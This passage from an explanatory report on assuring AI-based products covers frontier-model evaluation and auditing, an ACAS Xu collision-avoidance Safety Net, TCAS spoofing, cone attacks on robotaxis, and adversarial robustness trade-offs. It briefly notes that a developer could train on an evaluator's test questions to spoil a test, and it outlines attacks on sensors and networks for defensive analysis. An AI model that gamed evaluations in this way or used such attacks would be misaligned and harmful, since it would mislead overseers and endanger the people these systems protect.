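Developers of the largest models guard their weights closely, and auditors need to keep their test questions private. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a paper by thirty authors, led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's interface has to send the questions in readable form, so the developer could train on them and spoil the test. Trask and his co-authors know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator the readable weights of a leading model to protect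 a test.

Their alternative is to run the model and the questions inside protected hardware. They demonstrated this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, and held-back questions from a safety benchmark. This can keep the questions secret, but the evaluator still learns only how the model answers them. A full audit would also need the training records, the safety measures around the model and interviews with staff.

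### External auditors for six US companies

These problems will soon matter for the leading US developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In December, they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

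Under the deadlines, the auditors come before the standards for the controls they may have to examine. Until those standards exist, an auditor can study a company's systems but cannot report whether the company meets them. The accord is also nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so a company would not break any law by dismissing a critical auditor.

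Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules for auditors. The question is still a good one, because "external" means only that the auditor works for another organisation, not that the auditor is competent, has enough access or can afford to lose the client.

### Do certificates track quality?

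Certificate holders can even be less trustworthy than those without a certificate. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. He matched the sites that held a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, against safety ratings of about half a million sites. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

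Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Sites that people would otherwise distrust benefit most from a seal, so they have the strongest reason to apply, and an issuer that checks little will grant them one. Sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a stricter issuer, were slightly more trustworthy than average, which suggests that the quality of the check matters more than having a seal.

TRUSTe assessed privacy practices, while the ratings measured problems such as spam and harmful downloads, so a site could honestly meet the privacy criteria and fail on the others. But a visitor who took the seal as a sign that the site was safe could still be misled. The difference might also arise because sites that apply for the seal are larger and more complex, with more ways to go wrong. Edelman partly addressed this by comparing only complex commercial sites, and the difference remained. In 2014, TRUSTe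 settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

The evidence on management standards is more encouraging. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, so this comparison does not fully establish that the standard caused the difference. The study also measured the companies' success rather than the quality of their products.

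Adverse selection is mainly a problem for voluntary certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001. When the law requires every maker of insulin pumps to apply, buyers can't infer anything about a maker from the fact that it applied. Lax checking is a problem in both cases, as with PIP's implants. Certifiers could make their certificates easier to judge by publishing how many applicants they refuse and why. If nearly every applicant passes, a hospital can't learn much from the certificate about which pump to buy, though makers may still have improved their pumps in order to pass.

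## A worked example: an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Airliners carry a unit that tracks nearby aircraft and warns the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. The unit in general use is TCAS II, and its successor is the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for drones. ACAS Xu can also advise turns. Researchers have proposed neural networks for both and built much of a certification argument around them, so the proposal is a good test of how well the six activities fit together.

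### Why anyone wants a network

ACAS X chooses manoeuvres from tables computed in advance. In the tables for turns, each entry covers one combination of the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The entry gives the expected penalty for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no manoeuvre, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. About once a second, the system looks up the current situation and picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

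The tables are too big for onboard computers. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) put the raw calculation at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced table for ACAS Xu needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Neural networks are appealing because they need far less memory. According to *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022), 45 small networks totaling less than 3 MB can replace a 2 GB table.

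The networks only approximate the table. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the networks with the tables. Where the tables give "clear of conflict", the networks agreed 92% to 99% of the time, but where the tables give a turn, they agreed only 57% to 70% of the time. Most situations need no turn, so a single accuracy figure for the whole table would hide the lower agreement on turns.

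A wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a set of slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the official severity ratings for ACAS Xa. An incorrect or missing advisory is "hazardous", the class just below catastrophic, and a false advisory, given when there is no threat, is "major". One accident behind these ratings was a collision over Brazil in 2006. A business jet's crew had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were off, so neither aircraft got a warning, and everyone aboard the other, a Boeing 737, died. Because of these ratings, the FAA requires Level B of DO-178C, the second strictest, for software that could cause an incorrect advisory or an unannounced missing one.

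### How a Safety Net works

A Safety Net keeps the network and corrects its mistakes with a small extract from the table. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed the design for the turn advisories of ACAS Xu. It has five steps:

1. **Take the table as the specification.** The network is right when it gives the table's advisory, so nobody has to write a new requirement for the learned component.
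2. **Train the network on the whole table.** Auditors normally object when test data leak into the training data. Here the network will never meet an entry that is not in the table, so memorising the table is the aim.
3. **Find every error**, either by proof or by running the network on every entry.
4. **Store the errors**, each with the correct advisory, in a small lookup table.
5. **Consult the small table first in flight.** If the current situation is in it, the unit uses the stored advisory. Otherwise it uses the network's.

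A poor network is no less safe under this design than a good one. It just needs a larger lookup table.

For the third step, Damour and colleagues used formal verification. They divided the space of situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. A network passes a box if every advisory it can give inside it also appears at one of the corners. The full space has about 37 billion boxes, so they fixed both speeds and set the time to loss of vertical separation to zero, which left 304,000. They argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case. A bound-propagation tool took about 15 minutes, and exact solvers, including Reluplex, needed another 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it had left undecided. Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time.

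### Checking every entry

Christensen and colleagues replaced the proof with an exhaustive check. They worked on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance, and ran the networks on every entry in the tables. They compared 120 network designs, training each one five times. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 ReLU neurons. Training the networks to output only the winning advisory instead of reproducing all the scores also helped. For small networks, this cut the typical share of errors at least tenfold.

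| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the full table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Size of the whole Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| For comparison: every advisory in a plain list, one byte each | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

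Both Safety Nets fit into 512 MB. Christensen and colleagues compare them with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS Xu, which makes them about 860 and 18 times smaller. This comparison overstates the savings, because the simplified tables were never that large. The last row of the table gives a fairer comparison. These Safety Nets return only the advisory for the nearest entry in the lookup table, so a plain list of advisories would behave identically, use less memory and need no learned component. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. Packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain list to about 17 MiB.

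For the larger ACAS Xu tables, Boniol and colleagues used five binary decision diagrams instead of a network. A binary decision diagram is a tree of yes-or-no questions with identical branches merged. The diagrams give the same advisory as the original for every one of the roughly 90 million entries in each table. They take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB in total. They leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to avoid several intruders at once. A network could in principle keep the scores, but the best Safety Nets of 2026 leave them out too.

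So the published results do not yet give a good reason to use a network here. The example is still useful for studying assurance, but a manufacturer should probably ask whether a product needs a learned component before paying to assure one.

The storage needed may also grow sharply for the full system. Christensen and colleagues stress that the sizes they report are not estimates for a certified product, and put the full operating range of ACAS Xu at about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the system. If the networks still got 99.65% of entries right, each part would need 4.2 million corrections. With 40 parts, as in HCAS, and 13 bytes per correction in the compact format, the lookup tables alone would take about 2.2 GB.

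### Between the grid points

The two studies offer different guarantees. A box proof covers every distance and angle inside the box, including values between table entries, whereas an exhaustive check covers only the entries, which form a grid. The German system rounds any situation between grid points to the nearest one.

The rounding can be large. The HCAS grid has adjacent points at 9,000 and 11,000 feet, so the system treats an intruder 10,100 feet away as if it were 11,000 feet away. If the two aircraft are flying straight at each other at the speeds in the study, they take more than two seconds to cover that 900-foot difference.

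According to Christensen and colleagues, the original implementations interpolate the costs between grid points instead, which can lead to a different advisory. Suppose that a weak left turn costs 10 and a strong left turn 12 at one point, and that they cost 30 and 14 at the next. A quarter of the way from the first point to the second, the interpolated costs are 15 and 12.5, so the strong turn is better, but rounding to the nearer point gives the weak turn. The Safety Net can therefore match every entry in the table and still differ from the system it is meant to copy.

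The box proof determines the network's exact advisory only in the 87% of boxes whose corners all have the same advisory. In the rest, which are where the choice of manoeuvre changes, it shows only that the network gives one of the corner advisories at each point. The proof also covered only one pair of speeds. Neither guarantee is stronger in every respect, so a certificate that mentions "100% agreement" would need to state which one it means.

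### The evidence and EASA's objectives

Aviation engineers usually draw the development process as a V. Requirements go down the left side, from the whole aircraft to individual software and hardware items, and verification goes up the right. EASA adds a second V for the learned component, which makes a W. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the added part covers managing the data, training the model and verifying the result. Engineers then install the frozen model on the aircraft's computer and must show that it still behaves as it did after training.

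EASA's guidance lists numbered objectives for these stages. Christensen and colleagues match eleven of these objectives to the Safety Net. The table shows the most important ones, with the questions that seem to remain open.

| Objective | Evidence from the Safety Net | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Give numerical bounds on how well the model generalises (LM-04) | No uncorrected error at any grid point | Behaviour between grid points |
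| Verify the trained model against its requirements (LM-10) | Comparison with every table entry | Whether the table is right |
| Show that the model is stable and robust (LM-12, LM-13) | The grid includes all its own edge cases | The effect of inaccurate sensor readings |
| Verify the model once it is installed (IMP-11) | The same comparison | Repeating it on the aircraft's hardware |

The evidence for LM-10 is excellent, and much better than testing a sample could provide. It also addresses an FAA complaint that the draft industry standard concentrates on how people develop a model and pays too little attention to the finished model. For LM-04, an exhaustive check avoids the need for statistical bounds, which EASA expects will often be too loose to help with large networks.

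The robustness claim is weaker. If a small error in the measured distance moves the situation to the next grid point, the advisory may change from a weak turn to a strong one. The table would have changed in the same way, so the network passes the check, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

The last gap is that Christensen and colleagues ran everything on a workstation. A different processor may round numbers differently and change a close decision. This gap is easy to close by checking all 36.5 million vertical entries on the aircraft computer. The check takes about half an hour at the speed they measured, so it would take about two days on an aircraft computer 100 times slower.

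To put the evidence into an argument, Damour and colleagues wrote an assurance case with about 120 elements for their version. One of its defeaters is that copying a standardised table may not be enough to show that the product is acceptable. To address this, they simulated encounters and compared the network-based design with the original table. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, later developed argument patterns for the same system, based on the draft industry standard.

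### Rules that stop one level short

Neither the European guidance nor the industry standard is final. EASA (2026) lists the agency's documents. Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* dates from March 2024. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*, published in June 2026, extends the guidance to more automated systems and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning. EASA took comments on it until 12 August.

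Proposed Issue 03 also renumbers the objectives and splits LM-04 in two, so an applicant would have to give one bound on generalisation in advance and verify another afterwards. Christensen and colleagues say that the Safety Net satisfies the second requirement, but acknowledge that statistical bounds are still too loose to satisfy the first for large networks.

The industry standard has two names, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, because the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing it together. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee, mentions about 1,800 comments on an early ballot and a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a later target date of 31 December 2026.

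The main problem would remain after publication. The first version covers learned components only up to Level C, and EASA's initial policy also excludes Levels A and B. The FAA requires Level B for the advisory software in ACAS Xa, so a vertical Safety Net for airliners would have detailed evidence for many of the objectives but no standard under which to submit it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA gives no reduction in level merely because a learned component is one part of a larger system, so the lookup table's corrections would not by themselves justify less scrutiny of the network. A manufacturer could argue that a frozen network, checked on every input it can receive, is in effect ordinary software. That seems reasonable for this design, but a regulator would have to accept it case by case. A decision diagram avoids the dispute because it has no learned component and DO-178C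 already applies to it.

### What agreement with the table leaves out

A Safety Net relies on its table, so it can be no safer than the table is. Boniol and colleagues checked the five original tables against the ten properties that the Reluplex developers wrote for the networks. Four of the ten properties failed on at least one table, and 10 of the 46 individual checks failed. For each failure, the researchers found a specific situation in which the table breaks the property and confirmed it in the original data.

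This does not prove that the tables are dangerous. Reluplex had checked many of the properties on only a few networks, so some may be too broad for a whole table. The tables minimise an average penalty, and the advisory with the lowest average penalty may sometimes break a rule that sounds sensible. Somebody who understands flying has to decide in each case whether to change the rule or the table. Until then, the Safety Net would reproduce all of these decisions, and the check would count them as correct.

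Checking single decisions also does not show whether a whole encounter is safe, because each turn changes the next situation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) follows encounters step by step and concludes that the prototype's networks are unsafe. Other researchers have proved that networks for HCAS and VCAS avoid collisions under certain assumptions. A Safety Net would remove the dangers caused by the network's errors, but not any caused by the table or by rounding. It also behaves differently from the networks in those proofs, so it would need its own analysis.

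### Aircraft that are not there

Everything so far assumes that the intruder's reported position is roughly correct. In January 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, a warning about the existing system. It describes two weaknesses that researchers in Italy and Switzerland had reported.

| | False aircraft | Disabled advisories |
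|---|---|---|
| What the attacker does | Transmits radio signals with false positions | Imitates a ground station and sets the unit to its lowest sensitivity |
| Possible effect | Aircraft that do not exist appear on the display and may trigger advisories | The unit stops giving advisories |
| Nearest FAA severity class | Major (false advisory) | Hazardous (missing advisory) |
| Fix | None available | A newer transponder, or an upgrade to ACAS X |

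CISA considers both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory because they need very specific conditions, and it knows of no real case. Both would probably get a low feasibility rating in a threat analysis.

The false aircraft matter most for the Safety Net. A forged position can be well inside the ODD, so a range check will not reject it. The unit then issues the turn advisory that would be correct for a real intruder at that position, and the agreement check would still show 100%. The tables allow for random sensor errors, which scatter, but an attacker can keep a false track consistent from one second to the next. An attacker can also choose a moment when the aircraft has little room to manoeuvre, which might make the effect worse than "major".

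A joint hazard and threat analysis would turn this into a requirement on the equipment that receives the signals, for example to compare a reported position with a second source. No work on the network could satisfy that requirement. HCAS and VCAS rely on position broadcasts from every aircraft, and under their concept of operations the pilot judges whether an advisory is safe to follow. This gives some protection against false advisories in clear weather, but a drone has no pilot on board to make a visual check.

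The draft standard would not prompt anyone to do this analysis, because information security is outside its scope. The committee set up a group on the subject in 2025, and the group's report is also still a draft.

### Why few products are this easy

The Safety Net works because the right answer for every input was already known and there are few enough inputs to check them all. The network also does not change after training, and a simple range check can detect most situations outside the design limits. Few products with learned components have all these advantages.

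| Product | Is there a right answer for every input? | Can anyone check every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance network | Yes, in the table | Yes, on the grid |
| Insulin network that copies an older algorithm | Yes, from the algorithm | No, there are too many histories of readings |
| Camera that recognises pedestrians | Only for images that people have labelled | No |
| Chat assistant | Rarely | No |

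The insulin network comes closest. Its maker could compare it with the older algorithm on millions of histories and store the errors, but could not know that the list was complete. If the pump has enough computing power, running both and using the older algorithm's dose whenever they differ by more than a set amount would be safer. But the maker would then have to explain why the pump needs the network.

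Aviation will soon have to deal with products more like the camera. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European approvals to be for systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. If such a detector works from camera images, its maker will have no table to copy and must base its safety argument on test results, a narrow ODD and whatever safeguards the aircraft can carry.

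## Where the activities conflict or duplicate each other

Collecting the results of all six activities in one assurance case can reveal conflicts and duplicated work. A design that satisfies a safety engineer may create a weakness that a security engineer has to report. A test result that one of these engineers accepts may be the wrong kind of evidence for the other. Specialists may also ask for the same test several times under different names.

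### A safe stop that anyone can trigger

A driverless car that meets something it cannot interpret usually stops, because a stationary car rarely injures its passengers. In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel used this behaviour to immobilise Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco. The group's video told viewers to place a traffic cone on the bonnet of an empty car (Fortune, 2023). The car then normally stays put until someone removes the cone. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* opens with one such incident, in which the car flashed its side lights and did not move. Mission Local followed activists who stopped one car from each company within 45 minutes.

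The attack needs only a cone and no expertise, so a threat analyst would give it the highest feasibility rating. A hazard analyst could easily miss it, because a stationary car meets the safety requirement. But a stopped car can endanger people outside it. KQED reports that San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations. KQED does not attribute these incidents to cones, but an attacker could use one to stop a car outside a fire station.

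*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports the same conflict in the planning software of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. This software decides when to cruise, stop or change lane. One rule in Apollo adds a margin of 0.4 metres around obstacles and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining space is narrower than the car's assumed width of 2.11 metres. If a lane is 2.9 metres wide and there is a cardboard box just outside each edge, the two margins leave 2.1 metres, so the car stops, although it could drive down the middle with almost 40 centimetres to spare on each side. The rule is written in ordinary code, not learned, and the code implements it correctly.

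Wan and colleagues looked for such rules by writing "planning invariants", conditions under which nearby objects should not change the car's decision, such as all the boxes being off the road. Their tool, PlanFuzz, then moves simulated objects until the software breaks an invariant. It found nine flaws, seven of which could stop the car permanently.

Engineers can then correct one over-cautious rule without making the car drive less cautiously everywhere else. They might let it pass the boxes at walking speed with a smaller margin, though this would leave less room for error if a child steps out from behind one.

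Stopping is probably right when there is a cone on the bonnet, since the object could be a person or be covering a sensor. Neither company told KQED why a cone disables its cars. The practical remedy is to free the car quickly. Mission Local reported that company teams could arrive in about ten minutes, but this requires staff on call across the city. Remote help is cheaper but less dependable. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck near cones that were not blocking the road. It called for remote help twice, which made the problem worse.

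Making cars stop less readily creates other dangers. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one where a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan does not connect these incidents with the cones, but they show that a maker cannot solve the problem simply by making its cars keep going.

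### Redundant parts with a shared weakness

Two parts that fail independently can be far more reliable together than either is alone, but an attacker can make both fail at once. Networks trained on similar images tend to rely on similar features, so a pattern designed to fool one often fools another. If this happens half the time, a pattern that hides its wearer from the first network has a 50% chance of hiding the wearer from both, no matter how rarely both fail by accident.

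Using different kinds of sensor makes the attack harder but not impossible. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao and others, 2021), cited by Wan and colleagues, covers physical attacks against cameras and laser sensors together. Extra sensors also add cost, and engineers have to decide what the car does when the sensors' readings conflict.

*Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) describes an airbag that fires only if several signals, such as those from a crash sensor and a gyroscope, indicate a crash. This protects against one faulty sensor, but an attacker who controls the component that compares the signals could fire the airbag or disable it. A plausibility check on the firing command would make it harder for the attacker to fire the airbag, but safety engineers would then have to show that the check never blocks the airbag in a real crash.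 Nigam and colleagues suggest that whenever engineers add a protection against an unwanted action, they should reassess the hazard that the action fails to happen when needed.

### Robustness, accuracy and the choice of standard

Adversarial training adds deliberately altered images to a network's training data so that the network learns to resist such changes, but it usually makes the network less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

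| ImageNet classifiers | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Range of robust models | 50–84% | 26–64% |
| One of the stronger robust models | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Most accurate ordinary model | 91.0% | Not given, but usually close to zero for ordinary models |

These attacks can change every pixel by up to about 1.6% of its range. The loss of accuracy remains when the models compared have the same architecture, so the training method causes at least part of it.

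Suppose a product needs 85% accuracy on unaltered images and 60% under attack. The ordinary model in the table is accurate enough on unaltered images but almost certainly not under attack. The robust model meets the requirement under attack, but neither it nor any other robust model in the comparison exceeds 84% on unaltered images, so none meets both requirements.

The robust model makes fewer mistakes than the ordinary one only if attackers alter more than about one image in six. This assumes that the ordinary model gets every altered image wrong. If attackers alter a share q of the images, the ordinary model is right on 91(1 − q)% of all images and the robust one on (78.8(1 − q) + 62.1q)%. The two are equal when q is about 0.16.

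Very few products face that many attacks, so a safety engineer who looks only at average performance would choose the ordinary model. A security engineer can reasonably object that the average counts every mistake equally, while an attacker attacks when a mistake would do the most harm.

Better training may ease the conflict. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a method that achieved a higher mean of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack than nine earlier methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. This mean is useful for comparing methods but unsuitable as a product requirement, because 90% and 30% have the same mean as 60% and 60%. A maker should set a separate minimum for each accuracy. In some products, such as the insulin pump but rarely those with a camera, a simple guard can prevent the worst outcome. The maker can then also keep the network with higher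 ordinary accuracy and rely on the guard under attack.

### Logs and privacy

The pump's maker needs a record of readings and doses to investigate an overdose. Security engineers also want records, and Pavlitska and colleagues recommend logging as a defence against attacks that go unnoticed because nobody can trace a network's decisions. The EU AI Act generally requires the maker of a high-risk system to keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. If the pump takes a reading every five minutes, six months of logs would hold about 52,000 readings of one person's blood sugar. Data protection law still applies to these readings, so the maker has to justify what it collects and limit who sees it.

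The maker could keep only the log entries from the hours around an unusual dose. This would reveal less about the wearer, but the log might not show that a poisoned model has been giving slightly too much insulin for months. Encrypting a full log and restricting access preserves more evidence, but it adds keys that someone has to protect and may delay an urgent investigation.

The conflict is sharper for bias tests. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, a maker may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias if other data would not be enough. Other parties must not have access to these data, and the maker must delete them when it has corrected the bias or when their retention period ends, whichever comes first. Read literally, this could stop an outside auditor from repeating the test, although the AI Act elsewhere gives notified bodies full access to test data.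 The maker could run the auditor's program on the data before deleting them and hand over only the totals. But the auditor could not then look for wrongly labelled records, and nobody could test the next version on the same people's data.

### What to tell auditors and what to keep secret

An auditor needs to know a product's weaknesses, but an attacker could use the same information. The 2026 amendment increases the number of people who may receive it. If a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the original maker must give that company technical documents, information on known failure modes and access for testing, unless the maker has clearly ruled out such a use.

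Suppose a camera's neural network fails to detect anyone wearing a certain printed pattern, and only the maker knows this. A security analyst who assumes that attackers have no copy of the network may rate the attack as very difficult, so the product passes. The maker then gives the pattern to an auditor, and the auditor's report leaks with the pattern in it. An attacker now needs only a printer, so the product fails the same analysis though its design hasn't changed.

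Encryption engineers avoid this problem by designing systems that stay secure when everything except the key is public. If the key leaks, its owner can replace it. A blind spot in a neural network can't be fixed this way, and removing it may require retraining.

A common compromise is to give auditors and authorities the full details under a duty of confidentiality and to publish a summary. The AI Act's article on confidentiality has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Customers and independent researchers then cannot check the details. For example, Wan and colleagues could examine Apollo and Autoware because their code is public, but could not establish whether Waymo's or Cruise's software had the same flaws.

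The companies' silence about cones gave them little protection because the instructions were on TikTok. When anyone can discover a weakness by trying, secrecy mainly excludes people who might help fix it. Secrecy is more useful when an attacker would need millions of attempts, but a maker who relies on it should still plan for a leak.

### Finding conflicts before release

Nigam and colleagues show how software can detect contradictory requirements, using an emergency exit as the example. For safety, the door must be unlocked when there is a fire, but for security it must be locked when nobody has shown valid identification.

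The method first uses a program to find requirements that control the same output, here the lock. This takes little effort, but two requirements can share an output without conflicting, so a logic solver then searches for a situation in which they contradict each other. It found one, a fire with no valid identification. The engineers fixed this by locking the door only when there is neither a fire nor valid identification, and the solver can confirm that this removes the contradiction.

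The fix also lets anyone who can set off the fire detector open the door, and the solver's output does not show this. The detector is now part of the building's security, so it needs its own threat analysis. The same may happen in an AI-based product when engineers let a safety signal override a security control.

This example is simple enough to solve by eye. The method would be more useful for a product with hundreds of requirements, but Nigam and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and do not report testing it at that scale. It also finds only logical contradictions, so it would not detect that a security check delays an airbag for too long. They mention another tool that might find timing conflicts.

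PlanFuzz works later, on the finished program, and has stronger results. Wan and colleagues ran it on three planning programs in eight kinds of driving situation and found flaws in all three. A manual check found no false alarms. However, the tool needs the source code, and somebody has to write the invariants.

Both methods can find a conflict only if engineers have written down both of the conflicting requirements. A robotaxi maker might have the requirement "stop when unsure" but not "a passer-by must not be able to immobilise the car". Without the second, neither a solver nor a test would report the conflict.

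### One robustness test, several requests

Pavlitska and colleagues list nine standards, reports and laws relevant to neural networks in cars, and eight of them address robustness. Other industries have similar overlaps. Suppose a driverless forklift has a neural network that processes camera images and stops the forklift when a person is ahead. Several specialists and laws call for a robustness test, and a tester starts with 1,000 images of people in a warehouse.

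| Source of the request | Question | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | How often do dust, glare and vibration hide a person? | Miss rate under realistic disturbances |
| Security engineering | Can an attacker hide a person on purpose? | Success rate of the attack and the effort it took |
| EU requirements for high-risk AI | Does the system cope with errors and resist attacks? | Both results, compared with thresholds set in advance |
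| Cyber Resilience Act | Has the maker dealt with the cybersecurity risks? | The attack result and the measures taken |
| Machinery law | Can a fault or a foreseeable attack make the machine dangerous? | Both results, linked to hazards |

The tester could apply ten random disturbances to each of 1,000 images and find that the forklift's network misses a person in 30 of the 10,000 versions, or 0.3%. An attack on the same 1,000 images might succeed on 120 of them, or 12%. The two tests can share images, labels and equipment, but neither result can replace the other. If someone copied the 0.3% into the security file as the attack success rate, the file would understate that rate by a factor of 40.

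To make the results reusable, the first team to run the test should record the version of the network, the type and size of each change, and the attacker's assumed knowledge and computing power. The team may not need all these details itself, but recording them takes far less work than running five separate tests.

Products can also contain duplicate protections. Safety engineers often protect a message with a cyclic redundancy check, a number that reveals accidental corruption. Security engineers add a message authentication code, which uses a secret key to reveal deliberate changes as well. Nigam and colleagues point out that the authentication code can make the redundancy check unnecessary. In the insulin pump, removing the check would simplify the link between sensor and pump. But an expired key could make the pump reject genuine readings, so the safety engineers would need to analyse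 that failure first.

### What EU law lets a maker reuse

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products that can connect to other devices or networks. A high-risk AI system that meets them also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the maker's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. The 2026 amendment repeats this existing rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule does not cover accuracy or resistance to ordinary errors. A maker who relied on it for a face-recognition camera could reuse the attack result but would still need the miss rate for dust and glare.

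The insulin pump cannot use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. Its maker can still avoid duplication, because the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the medical-device assessment, and the maker can add AI risks to its existing risk and quality management systems instead of creating new ones.

Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, describes complaints that their makers often faced redundant duties. In response, the amendment allows the European Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify them. Until then, the pump's maker cannot be sure which parts of its file it will be able to leave out.

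**Machinery** is handled differently. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will move into machinery law. The forklift's maker will therefore work mainly with one machine-safety law instead of two, although the Cyber Resilience Act still applies. However, the automatic credit for cybersecurity refers to a part of the AI Act that no longer applies directly to machinery, so the Commission would have to provide an equivalent in the new machinery requirements. Separate rules could also diverge, so the same camera network might have to meet different requirements in a forklift and a toy, even though the amendment requires a consistent level of protection.

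Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can follow the harmonised standards for the AI Act and get the same presumption that they comply. This does not yet help with the forklift's camera, since the European Parliament counted only one such standard in October 2026, on quality management. The Cyber Resilience Act is at a similar stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced a standard of general principles in November 2026, with more than 30 others in preparation.

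The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment also confirms that adding AI to a product does not by itself force the maker to use an outside assessor. Where product law allows self-assessment using harmonised standards, the maker can keep that option if it also follows standards that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. This avoids an outside assessment but removes a chance for someone other than the maker to find a mistake.

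### Should the teams stay apart?

Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework keeps safety and security work relatively independent and has the teams exchange information at set points. Their reasons, as summarised in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), are that the two communities differ in their processes, information, language and professional philosophy.

Independence also helps catch errors, because one team may notice a danger that the other overlooks. Comparing the teams' separate lists can indicate how many dangers both have missed. Suppose one team finds 30 dangers and the other 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team has found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If its 24 are also about 60% of all dangers, there are about 40 in total. The teams have found 36 between them, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same difficult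 cases.

A merged analysis can also omit problems that only one profession cares about. The attack-fault trees of Pekaric and colleagues include confidentiality breaches only if they can lead to a system failure. For the insulin pump, the analysis would omit a leak of medical records that did not affect dosing.

The main reply is that a second look helps only with dangers that both teams are looking for. If neither team considers how a security check might delay an airbag, both will miss that danger. Nigam and colleagues add that separate teams tend to discover conflicts late, when fewer solutions are available. The teams' errors may not be independent either, for example if both work from the same mistaken diagram.

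These arguments support regular exchange between the teams more than a complete merger. The teams could agree on one description of the product, list the dangers separately, and then compare their lists and requirements before the design becomes expensive to change. They would still need someone with the authority to settle conflicts, since no analysis can determine how much privacy to give up for a complete log or how readily a car should stop.

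## Keeping assurance valid when the product or its threats change

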